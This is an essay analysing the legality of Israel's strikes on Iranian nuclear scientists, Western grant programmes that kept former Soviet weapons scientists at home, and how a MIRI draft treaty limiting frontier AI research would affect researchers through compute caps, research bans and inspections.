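Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, takes the most permissive position. By O'Connell's account, he would let a state strike if it believes that the enemy's leaders intend to attack, that they are acquiring the means, and that this is the "last window of opportunity" to stop them. She answers that Iran had not decided to produce a weapon. That is a problem for Israel even under Schmitt's test, which depends on the enemy's intentions as well as its capabilities.

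The same limits on targeting bind the aggressor and the victim in a war, as Dawn's *Tracking international humanitarian law violations in the US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) explains. But under the Human Rights Committee's general comment, a state whose aggression kills people violates the right to life in article 6. If Israel's attack was aggression, its killing of a scientist would then breach that right even if he was a lawful target under the law of war.

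### When a civilian scientist loses protection

The parties to an armed conflict may attack combatants, but they may attack civilians only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". This rule appears in article 51(3) of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Israel, Iran and the United States have not ratified. Most lawyers think the rule binds these states anyway as customary law, though the United States does not accept that every part of the article has that status.

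The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) spent five years discussing with experts what direct participation means. The experts could not agree on several points, so in 2009 the ICRC published its own interpretation, which is influential but not binding. It sets three conditions, and a civilian's act must meet all of them to count as direct participation.

One condition, the threshold of harm, is that the act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm need not have happened yet. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Schmitt argued that helping to build a nuclear weapon easily meets this condition, because merely possessing one limits what the other side dares to do. He cited Ukraine's hesitation to strike hard inside Russia. The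 argument is convincing for a weapon under construction but weaker where a government has not decided to build one, because harm from the scientist's work is then possible rather than likely.

Another condition, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to harm one party to the conflict in support of another. This depends on the purpose of the work rather than the worker's feelings about it, so a scientist whom the state forces to build a warhead meets the condition as fully as a willing one. Someone wholly unaware of the work's purpose does not. Schmitt accepted that research that only happens to help a weapons programme is not enough, even if it contributes a good deal.

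A civilian loses protection only while taking part in hostilities, so an attacker needs evidence of what a scientist is doing now. Much of the evidence against the men killed in Iran in 2025 concerns the Amad Plan, and work done 22 years earlier for a different purpose cannot make someone a target.

Direct causation is the hardest condition for an attacker to meet. In the ICRC's interpretation, the act must cause the harm "in one causal step", either alone or as an integral part of a specific military operation. Work that only builds up a state's capacity to do harm is indirect participation, and the ICRC gives scientific research and weapons design as examples. Manufacture, testing, fitting the warhead to a missile, and a political decision to fire it all come between a physicist's calculation and a nuclear explosion. The calculation therefore does not meet the ICRC's test, even if the weapon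 could not have been built without it.

The ICRC illustrates the distinction with a civilian who drives an ammunition truck. He is taking a direct part in hostilities if he delivers shells to guns that are firing at the front, but not if he drives the same shells from the factory to a port. In the second case, the enemy may still bomb the truck, because ammunition is a military target, but it must count the driver as a civilian when it weighs the expected harm.

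A practical reason for this narrow reading is that much of the population, from farmers to bankers, contributes something to a modern war, and a test such as "materially facilitating harm" would expose most of them to attack.

The ICRC also recorded some dissent in a footnote (122 in its own edition, though Schmitt cites it as 121). The experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, but some doubted whether this could hold in extreme situations where one civilian's expertise might decide the outcome of a war. They gave the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. The ICRC did not adopt this exception in the footnote. Even as the doubters described it, the exception would cover very few people, because it requires exceptional expertise that could decide a conflict already under way.

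### The wider tests of Parks and Schmitt

W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, would have allowed attacks on many more scientists. In a 1990 article that Schmitt quotes, he distinguished the general war effort, whose workers keep their protection, from the "military effort", in which he included the scientists who developed radar and rockets in the Second World War. He thought these scientists were far closer to combatants than to civilians. In a 1989 memorandum he suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a civilian may be open to attack if the state exempts him from military service because he is more valuable in his job.

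The rule of thumb cannot be the only test. Britain exempted miners, dockers and farm workers from conscription in the Second World War for the same reason, but Parks did not propose attacking farm workers. The rule also makes a scientist's safety depend on his government's staffing decisions.

Schmitt's test, which he first proposed in 2004, is how critical a person's work is to the use of force against the enemy. A civilian whose work is indispensable to that use of force is taking a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt was one of the ICRC's experts, and he recalled that the argument became most heated over people who assemble improvised bombs. The ICRC considered planting and detonating a bomb to be participation, but assembling one to be preparation. The experts with military experience firmly rejected this, because such bombs were killing more coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan than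 any other weapon, often close to where they had been made.

The comparison with a bomb-maker supports targeting nuclear scientists less than Schmitt suggests. He argued that closeness in time and place helped to make the bomb-maker a participant in hostilities, but a warhead designer is usually far from any battlefield and years from any use of the weapon. The comparison then rests on the importance of the work, which the ICRC rejected as a consideration because ordinary civilians do so much of the essential work in a war.

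Schmitt would interpret direct participation broadly in doubtful cases, because he thinks this encourages civilians to keep away from the fighting. But he also accepted that a coerced scientist is a participant, and someone forced to work in a weapons laboratory cannot respond to that incentive by staying away.

Schmitt published his analysis on 18 June 2025, five days into the war. He was inclined to think the killings complied with the law of war, but said he did not have enough facts to decide. He wanted to know, among other things, how advanced the programme was, what each man did, how critical that work was, and whether Iran could deliver a weapon. His factual background included media reports that Iran could make a bomb within weeks. Later reporting undercut this, since neither the CIA nor Mossad believed that Iran had started to build one. By Schmitt's criteria, the case that the killings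 were lawful now looks weaker than it did that week.

Others rejected it from the start. O'Connell told Mekay that the killings violated the law of war, which allows attacks only on members of the armed forces and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Dumont and Budelmann concluded that the scientists were civilians and that killing them deliberately was a war crime. They described the American position as a minority view opposed by an overwhelming expert consensus. Schmitt remembered more sympathy among the experts present for treating nuclear weapons differently. The ICRC's footnote fits both accounts fairly well, since it records a general view that scientists are protected and some doubts about extreme cases.

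D'Alessandra considered the scientists lawful targets only if Iran was actively pursuing a weapon and their work was essential to producing it. The disagreement is therefore both legal and factual, and an attacker must win on both points. Proof that a scientist was designing a warhead would not persuade a lawyer who thinks design is indirect participation that he was a lawful target.

### A warhead designer and a professor

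A hypothetical case of two people shows where the tests differ. Two states are at war, and one has ordered its engineers to finish a nuclear warhead within months. A civilian engineer is designing its detonation system. A professor in the same city teaches neutron physics, which her students need for running reactors and treating cancer as well as for building weapons. Three of her former students work on the warhead, but she does not.

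| Test | Warhead designer | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC guidance, "one causal step" | May not be attacked | May not be attacked |
| Doubts in the ICRC's footnote | Perhaps a target, if his expertise could decide the war | May not be attacked |
| Parks | Target, if he holds a key post | Probably may not be attacked |
| Schmitt | Probably a target | May not be attacked |
| Article 6, if there were no war | May not be killed unless he threatens life imminently | Same |

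Targeting the professor would be unlawful under nearly every test. The ICRC treats training as indirect participation unless it prepares people for a particular hostile act, and Schmitt would find no belligerent nexus in a general physics course. Only Parks's rule of thumb might make her a lawful target, if the government exempted her from military service because it needed more physicists.

Whether the law permits killing the designer depends on which test is right, and the ICRC's is the safer rule. It would sometimes protect a man whose work is more dangerous than a soldier's, but an attacker can apply it without guessing how much one person matters to a secret project. Such guesses are unreliable, as Allied scientists showed when they overestimated Heisenberg.

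Real scientists are also harder to classify than the invented designer and professor. Most of those on Israel's 2025 list held university posts, so the same person was often both. Suppose a professor spends one afternoon checking a calculation for the weapons programme. She keeps her protection from attack under the ICRC's guidance, but under Schmitt's test she might lose it if the calculation was critical. Lawyers would then have to decide whether she regains it when she goes home.

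### Scientists with military rank

A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target in wartime, whatever his duties. The enemy may attack him at any time, even while he sleeps, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Dumont and Budelmann wrote that Fakhrizadeh had done his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar body, but that nobody could confirm the same about the scientists who died in June 2025.

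Whether a scientist is a civilian depends on whether he currently belongs to the armed forces. Fereydoun Abbasi was a veteran of the Revolutionary Guards, but a veteran is a civilian again once he has left. A post at SPND does not prove membership either, because defence ministries employ civilians. Under article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat him as one.

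Rank makes no such difference in peacetime. If Fakhrizadeh died outside an armed conflict, as Callamard thought, article 6 protected him whether or not he was an officer. She reached the same conclusion about Soleimani, who was a general.

### Strikes on homes and the deaths of relatives

When Israel bombed a scientist's apartment building, whether the strike was lawful depended first on whether he was a lawful target. If he was a protected civilian and the building had no military use, the attack was unlawful even if he was alone in it. By contrast, Dumont and Budelmann thought that plants enriching uranium to 60 per cent could be military targets, so a scientist who died inside one might be an incidental casualty of a lawful attack.

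If the scientist himself is a lawful target, he can in principle be attacked at home. Lawyers who follow the ICRC's guidance would dispute this for a civilian scientist, because under that guidance he regains protection after each specific hostile act. The military experts at the ICRC's meetings thought that bomb-makers remained targets away from the workshop, and by analogy a weapons designer would too. But his family and neighbours remain civilians on any view, and the attacker has to take them into account.

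The rule of proportionality in attack forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Unlike the human-rights proportionality test that judges applied to Russian travel bans, it does not depend on whether a milder measure would have achieved the same aim. It does depend on what the attacker expected, so a death toll alone does not prove a violation. However, a commander who bombs an apartment block at night has little basis for claiming that he expected the target's neighbours to be out.

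To justify the deaths of ten civilians in Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi's building, or of the fifteen who died with Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, Israel would have to show a large military advantage from killing one man. It could argue that preventing a nuclear-armed Iran would save far more lives, but the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol excludes advantages that would appear only in the long term. Delaying a bomb that Iran had not decided to build is a distant and uncertain gain. The evidence that the killings delayed the programme is doubtful, which also weakens the legal case for them.

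Several states, including Britain, measure the advantage from an attack as a whole rather than part by part. Israel could argue on this basis that killing about a dozen specialists together brought a much greater advantage than killing any one of them. It would then also have to count the civilians who died in all the strikes.

The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a time or weapon that puts fewer bystanders at risk. Attackers had earlier killed Iranian scientists in their cars, with far fewer other deaths, so bombing a home was not the only possible method. Israel might answer that it had to strike everyone at once, before the survivors went into hiding. That is a serious argument for the strikes on the first night, but it does not explain the one that killed Saber 11 days later, since he had already survived one attack.

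Outsiders cannot test these justifications without knowing what the planners expected. The Human Rights Committee wrote in its general comment that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks, the legal basis for specific attacks, and whether they considered less harmful alternatives. Israel named scientists it had killed and said intelligence supported targeting them, but it did not publish the intelligence or its casualty estimates.

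### The killings of 2026

There is much less dispute about whether the second war was an armed conflict. Just Security, a New York legal journal, wrote that the bombardment that began on 28 February 2026 unequivocally put the United States, Israel and Iran in an armed conflict.

The legality of the decision to attack remains disputed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that the American and Israeli strikes violated the Charter, according to AP's *US and Israeli attacks on Iran put further strain on international law* (2026). Marieke de Hoon, a specialist in international criminal law at the University of Amsterdam, called them a crime of aggression because Iran had not attacked and was not about to. The American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said the United States was acting lawfully to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

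If CNN's Israeli source was right that the targets included people who could replace the dead scientists, the law on the choice of targets is clearer than it was in 2025. A person who might join a weapons programme later is not taking part in hostilities now. The ICRC's test protects such a person. Schmitt's does too, because someone who has not begun the work cannot be indispensable to it. Mohammad Reza Kia, the former doctoral candidate whose funeral CNN described, would be a lawful target only if he belonged to the armed forces or Israel had undisclosed evidence that he was already working on a weapons programme.

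Missile engineers are a harder case than nuclear scientists, because Iran was firing missiles throughout the war. An engineer who designs next year's model is only building up capacity, but one who prepares a particular missile for launch that night is part of a specific operation and has lost protection from attack even under the ICRC's guidance. Press TV's tribute to Mahsa Taheri, the missile scientist killed in the war, does not make clear which kind of work she did.

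The strikes on universities raise the same problem for buildings. A university is a civilian object unless its use makes an effective contribution to military action, and that has to be true of the particular laboratory. Janina Dill, a scholar of the law and ethics of war, stressed in comments published by ELAC, a research institute at Oxford, that attackers must distinguish military from civilian objects and take every feasible precaution. *Universities are not military targets* (2026), in Times Higher Education, rejects the suggestion that Iranian universities should drop research that might attract bombing, because this shifts the attacker's duty onto the victim. The article shows the ruins of the data centre at Sharif University of Technology, which was struck on 6 April.

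Investigators have examined other attacks more closely than the killings of scientists. According to Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran analysed two American airstrikes of 28 February, one of them on a primary school in Minab. As the article's title suggests, a lawyer has already criticised the mission's reasoning on war crimes, even though the case did not involve a weapons scientist.

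A court may never rule on the scientists' deaths. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the International Criminal Court, so its prosecutor would normally need a referral from the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its own territory, but that would expose Iranian officials to prosecution too.

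## Paying weapons scientists to stay: the programmes for former Soviet specialists

Under the human-rights proportionality test, a state may restrict people only if no milder measure would work. Most of the governments discussed so far never tried incentives instead of prohibitions. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research at home, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills abroad. The offer restricted no one's freedom, and scientists who refused it were no worse off than before.

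### The fear of emigration after 1991

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a 2004 lecture by the security analyst Deborah Yarsike Ball. Nuclear physicists reportedly went on hunger strike and looked for work as tram operators. Vladimir Nechai, director of the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself in 1996. According to the scholarly network PONARS Eurasia, his staff had gone unpaid for more than five months and he could no longer bear being unable to help them.

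The Soviet state had kept its weapons scientists in closed cities and rarely let them travel. Western governments now feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them, and some were looking for foreign employers. Igor Domaradskij, who had helped run a biological weapons laboratory at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). Iranian recruiters later reportedly offered Russian biologists as much as $5,000 a month.

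### How the International Science and Technology Center worked

US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow on 17 February 1992, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the founding agreement that November. The centre opened only in March 1994, on a provisional basis, because the Russian parliament had not ratified the agreement. Canada, Norway, South Korea and others later contributed money.

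A group of scientists proposed a civilian project through their institute, and the centre's staff reviewed it. A governing board of officials from the member states then decided whether to fund it. Russia had a seat on the board and also approved projects itself, so Western governments were not recruiting its weapons scientists without its knowledge. The centre paid the grants directly to the scientists, tax-free, which mattered when institutes were months behind with wages. It prohibited classified work, audited the projects and sent staff to inspect them.

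Grantees could stay at their weapons institutes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1995 that the centre had made a good start. But it warned that some grantees may have spent the rest of their time on weapons research, because most still worked at institutes that developed weapons and the grants did not always cover all their time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeated this warning in a 1996 assessment of the centre.

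By the end of 2017 the centre had funded more than 4,200 projects worth $1.2 billion and given grants to over 76,000 scientists, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. Only $569.4 million of this was research grants, or about $7,500 per scientist over more than two decades. In 2010 it paid $25.5 million to over 11,000 people, or about $2,300 each, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. At these rates the centre could make staying at home bearable for scientists, but it could not have outbid Iran for them.

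The centre's own totals do not agree. ISTC's *Fact Sheet*, an undated later brochure, gives a total of more than $1.6 billion and reports that Russia alone had benefited from about $1.5 billion by 2015. The Russian figure exceeds the $1.2 billion that the centre had earlier reported for all countries up to 2017. The two documents may count different kinds of contribution.

### Russia's withdrawal and the centre's work today

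President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree on 11 August 2010 to withdraw Russia from the agreement. At the time, 342 of the centre's 448 active projects were in Russia. Glenn Schweitzer, the centre's first director, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2012) that since about 2006 Russian spokesmen had been describing the conversion of weapons scientists to civilian work as complete. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* adds that Russian officials resented the centre's tax exemption and feared espionage. They also pointed out that most Soviet-era specialists had retired or died and that Russia was again funding its own science.

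Russia let existing projects finish, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015. The centre moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, and has since worked with far fewer scientists. In 2016 it paid about $3.5 million to 1,129 of them, according to an ISTC project page.

An agreement that took full effect in December 2017 allows the centre to work anywhere in the world on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. ISTC reported that in December 2025 its board approved three Japanese-funded projects, one on how wild cereals adapt to radiation and two on producing hydrogen. Its programme for autumn 2026 includes a conference on diseases that pass from animals to people and a course on measuring seismic waves. Scientists who have never worked on a weapon could do much of this work.

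Russia now accuses the centre in Astana of helping to develop biological weapons. The centre denies this and says Russian officials approved the projects they now denounce. In January 2026 the White House listed a sister organisation in Ukraine, but not the centre, among the international bodies that the United States would leave.

### Ball and Gerber's survey of Russian scientists

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) provides the best evidence on whether grants changed scientists' minds. Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber was a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. The US State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the grants it was funding through the ISTC.

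Half the respondents had received Western grants, 12 per cent had applied without success, and 38 per cent had never applied. The survey included people who had done weapons research, but Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. The sample therefore omits the nuclear weapons laboratories, which had caused much of the alarm.

About 21 per cent of respondents said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field, including 12 per cent of those with Western grants and 25 per cent of the rest. (These figures are not quite consistent, since two equal groups with those rates would average 18.5 per cent, and the Wilson Center's summary does not explain the difference.) Older scientists, women and people living around Moscow were less willing to go. Those who had worked on weapons were neither more nor less willing than others.

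The 21 per cent figure is a poor forecast of how many would leave. The respondents had no job offer in front of them, and someone who would "consider" a job in Tehran might turn it down after seeing the contract. Anyone who planned to sell secrets also had a good reason to answer no. The difference between the two groups is more informative, but respondents with Western grants may have known which answer their funders hoped for.

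The groups may also have differed before anyone received a grant. Scientists who applied to Western programmes probably had more Western colleagues and better English, and would have preferred working in the West to working in a country like North Korea even without a grant. Adjusting the results for age, sex and place of work cannot remove such a difference in outlook. According to the abstract of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a 2005 conference paper on the same data, Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to work in such countries. If grants simply went to abler people with better prospects, Russian grants should have shown the same pattern as Western ones. Talent alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a prior leaning towards the West remains plausible.

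Comparing grantees with rejected applicants would be fairer, because both groups wanted Western money. The published summary combines rejected applicants with people who never applied. There were only about 72 rejected applicants, so a rate of 25 per cent among them would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A grant programme with a fixed cut-off would allow a better test. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave emergency grants to Soviet scientists with at least three recent publications, so a researcher could compare people who just qualified with people who just missed the cut-off. The ISTC chose projects on their merits and had no such cut-off.

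Most respondents also approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, which suggests that many Russian scientists did not expect grants alone to keep these researchers from leaving. Their approval cannot justify such controls, because a majority cannot give up the rights of colleagues who disagree.

### Whether the money sustained weapons institutes

Critics say the grants sustained the institutes that had built the Soviet arsenal. The strongest evidence concerns a separate programme, the US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that it helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek. More than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in the projects GAO examined did not claim any weapons experience. About 15 per cent were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on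 Soviet weapons, as Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reported. The Moscow Times (2011) cited what appears to be the same finding in an article about the ISTC, although GAO had examined the Energy Department programme.

How much this matters depends on what the donors wanted. If they wanted to weaken Russia's arms industry, paying its staff was a mistake. As a way to deny technology to Iran or North Korea, though, the payments succeeded whenever a specialist stayed at a Russian institute instead of joining a foreign one. Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so keeping a few more designers employed there changed little. An analyst quoted by the Lincoln Daily News (2011) similarly said that Russia's military institutes were a small threat to the United States compared with the Iranian and North Korean programmes.

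The recruitment of young scientists is a more serious problem, even for technology denial. A programme meant to contain a fixed and ageing group of experts was helping to train new ones, who would need jobs too. Institutes can also export knowledge without losing any staff. Some that received American money were supplying expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*. Bushehr is a civilian plant whose spent fuel Russia was to take back, so this is weak evidence of help with weapons, but it shows that grants to individual scientists cannot control what their institutes sell.

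### Why the small number of known defections proves little

In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) wrote that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders or handymen. Supporters of the grants can cite this as success, while sceptics can reply that few specialists would have gone abroad anyway. Settling the question would require an estimate of how many would have gone abroad without the grants, and even the number who did is uncertain. *Issues in Science and Technology* reported that about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that nobody knew how many had gone to states of concern.

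Even a low number may include a serious loss. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American bomb secrets to Moscow, could do great damage. In 2011 the IAEA reported that a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Press reports identified him as a former Soviet specialist from Nechai's laboratory. He said he had not worked on weapons in Iran, and his official task was to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives.

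Specialists could also pass on tacit knowledge without emigrating, by teaching foreign students, and grants that kept them at home would not prevent this. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the problem was increasingly foreigners training at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. At least three of the weapons scientists whom Israel killed in 2025 had earned doctorates in Russia.

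Besides relying on grants, Russia was refusing passports to people who had held secrets, such as Arkadiy Bartik. The most knowledgeable specialists were therefore the most likely to face a travel ban. If few of them left, the bans may be part of the reason.

### Which restrictions grants could replace

A milder alternative makes a restriction unnecessary only if it deals with the same danger, the state can offer it, and it works well enough. Grants are most convincing as an alternative to exit controls, because both aim to keep a specialist from taking a foreign job. They are also cheap. Even if some specialists needed ten times the ISTC's $7,500 per scientist, that would be a small amount to spend to avoid confining them for years.

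Grants persuade most people but not the determined seller, who is the one a government fears, and the National Academies accepted that the centre could not prevent determined espionage. This is a reason to stop a person against whom there is evidence, but not to confine all his colleagues. Offering grants widely and restricting only the few people under suspicion would be less intrusive than the Russian rule, and probably no less effective, since that rule still let people meet foreigners at home.

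Grants are a much weaker alternative to teaching bans and visa bars, because a student who applies to Delft wants to learn something, and money to stay at home does not give her that. For such students, the milder alternative to a ban is individual vetting.

### Whether the offer could have worked in Iran

In a talk announced by Stanford FSI, an American scientist who visited Russia's secret nuclear cities six weeks after the Soviet collapse credited the cooperation that followed to mutual respect, similar objectives and a shared scientific tradition. Poverty and official consent also mattered. The table compares these conditions with those in Iran.

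| Condition | Russia in the 1990s | Iran since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| The government agreed to the programme | Yes, and it approved projects | Only for some civilian work under the 2015 deal |
| Scientists needed the money | Yes, wages were months late | Less so, since the state still wanted their work |
| Donors could pay them and check the work | Yes, with site visits and audits | Hardly, because of sanctions and limited access |
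| Their skills had civilian uses | Often | Often, and many already taught at universities |

Only the last condition clearly held. A Russian grantee's employer could not pay him, and his government was glad for someone else to do it. An Iranian weapons scientist who took American money would have risked a charge of espionage. The case of Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist who went to the United States in 2009, shows how great that risk was. American officials said he had been a willing informant, and the CIA reportedly agreed to pay him about $5 million. Amiri said he had been kidnapped. He returned to Iran in 2010, and the government hanged him in 2016.

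Loyalty would have been a further obstacle. Fereydoun Abbasi stayed in nuclear work after a bomb nearly killed him, so a grant of a few thousand dollars would hardly have drawn him away. The Russian survey measured scientists' willingness to leave for a foreign state, so it does not show whether people like him would stop working for their own.

Iran accepted some civilian cooperation. According to Index on Censorship, Iranians work with Israelis and Palestinians at SESAME, a research centre in Jordan. Two of the Iranian scientists killed in 2010, Masoud Alimohammadi and Majid Shahriari, had been involved in it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran also agreed to turn its underground enrichment plant at Fordow into a research centre and to produce isotopes there with Russian help. The United States left the deal in 2018, and the Russian partner suspended the work in late 2019 after Iran resumed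 enrichment there.

No one seems to have publicly offered Iran's weapons scientists grants like those offered to Russia's, so nobody knows how many would have accepted. Such an offer would have needed the agreement of Iran's government, which denied having a weapons programme. An attacker could therefore fairly argue that grants were not available as an alternative to killing the scientists. But this does not show that every milder measure had failed, because the 2015 deal restricted Iran's nuclear work without requiring individual scientists to defy their government.

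## What an AI agreement aimed at expertise would do to researchers

States have not yet agreed to limit who may develop the most capable AI systems, so any judgment of how such an agreement would affect researchers must rely on drafts and older cases. Most drafts begin by limiting chips, because the processors that train advanced AI are expensive, few factories make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Research leaves much less for an inspector to find, but some people who set out to limit chips have concluded that they must limit research too.

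### Why a limit on chips creates pressure to limit research

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. As researchers find better algorithms and data, the same result takes fewer operations. Suppose that a result needs 10^26 operations today. After two years it would need about 1.1 × 10^25 if efficiency improved threefold a year, or about 2.8 × 10^24 if it improved sixfold. A treaty that capped training runs at 10^25 operations would therefore prevent anyone from achieving the result for only about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one, even if nobody cheated.

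The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Its estimates of the efficiency gain were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. Sixfold is within that range, but nobody has established it as the true rate.

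Other researchers' estimates are similar or much higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly three to four times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16 or 60 times, depending on how one averages the data. MIRI, a Berkeley group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its staff also wrote the most detailed draft agreement, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The table shows how long that cap would delay a result that needs 10^26 operations today.

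| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

The two highest rates describe later developers catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. Those developers can learn from the leader's methods and its models' output, so the rates are a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move if nobody were allowed to lead.

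The simple division may also overstate the danger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency in a run of 10^15 operations but increases it a thousandfold in a run of 10^25. If most past progress came from such algorithms, researchers under a cap would gain much less than the table suggests. They would also struggle to discover new ones, because the large gains appear only in runs they are not allowed to carry out. In that case, a limit on chips would slow research even if no law restricted research itself.

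Many useful ideas in AI need little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or the equivalent, for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Scher and colleagues also present research limits as the lesser evil. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After four years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, the same chips could achieve the same result in about nine days. If the trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would rather restrict thousands of researchers. The argument is serious, but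 it depends on the gains continuing at small scale, which is disputed.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead the coalition, and an international technical body would do the daily work. The draft would restrict research that materially advances progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would also restrict research that makes the agreement harder to verify.

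The proposed research ban would cover better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites that inspectors do not watch, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. For example, a method that lets a chemist train a drug-discovery model on a tenth of the data may also reduce the data needed to train general-purpose models.

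The technical body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which governments must monitor, and prohibited work, which they must prevent. Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. They would also have to penalise anyone who did it, in proportion to the offence but severely enough to deter others. Scher thinks the penalties could include prison. In a footnote, he and his co-authors suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

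If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately for thirty days, after which the change would need American and Chinese approval. A researcher might therefore find that an experiment done a few days earlier had become illegal. Article 15 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to punish an act that was not an offence when it was committed, and states may not suspend that rule even in an emergency. Governments would have to publish each change before enforcing it and apply it only to later work. The draft lets researchers ask the technical body where the boundary lies, but this would help only those who can wait for an answer.

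### How inspectors would check compliance

American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked in related fields. They would also track whether and where these people worked, and place auditors in selected organisations. Inspectors would examine medium-sized training runs for unfamiliar methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence that somebody had broken the research ban.

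Scher later listed 28 possible methods, some of them much more intrusive. High-risk researchers might have to run monitoring software on their work computers, submit papers for review before publication, or work in secure rooms without their phones. Governments might also use sting operations and lie detectors. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best means of finding secret projects, and automated code review among the best for monitoring known laboratories. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

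Scher concedes that scientists have not shown lie detectors to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. If a test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 20,000 honest researchers, 1,000 people would come under suspicion. That might be tolerable if they only faced a second interview, but not if they lost their jobs.

The best safeguards in the draft protect whistleblowers. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute or restrict the movement of people who report violations in good faith, and would offer them and their families asylum. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts could not prevent such reports. A researcher's own government could observe her interview, and officials would have to keep personal information confidential as far as possible.

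Researchers under suspicion would get much less protection. The draft does not mention a lawyer at the interview or a right to refuse questions, and only states can use its dispute procedure. A researcher whom the technical body wrongly classed as doing prohibited work would have to rely on a national court, which might not be able to help. Negotiators could easily fill this gap by adding an independent tribunal that could see the evidence and overrule the technical body.

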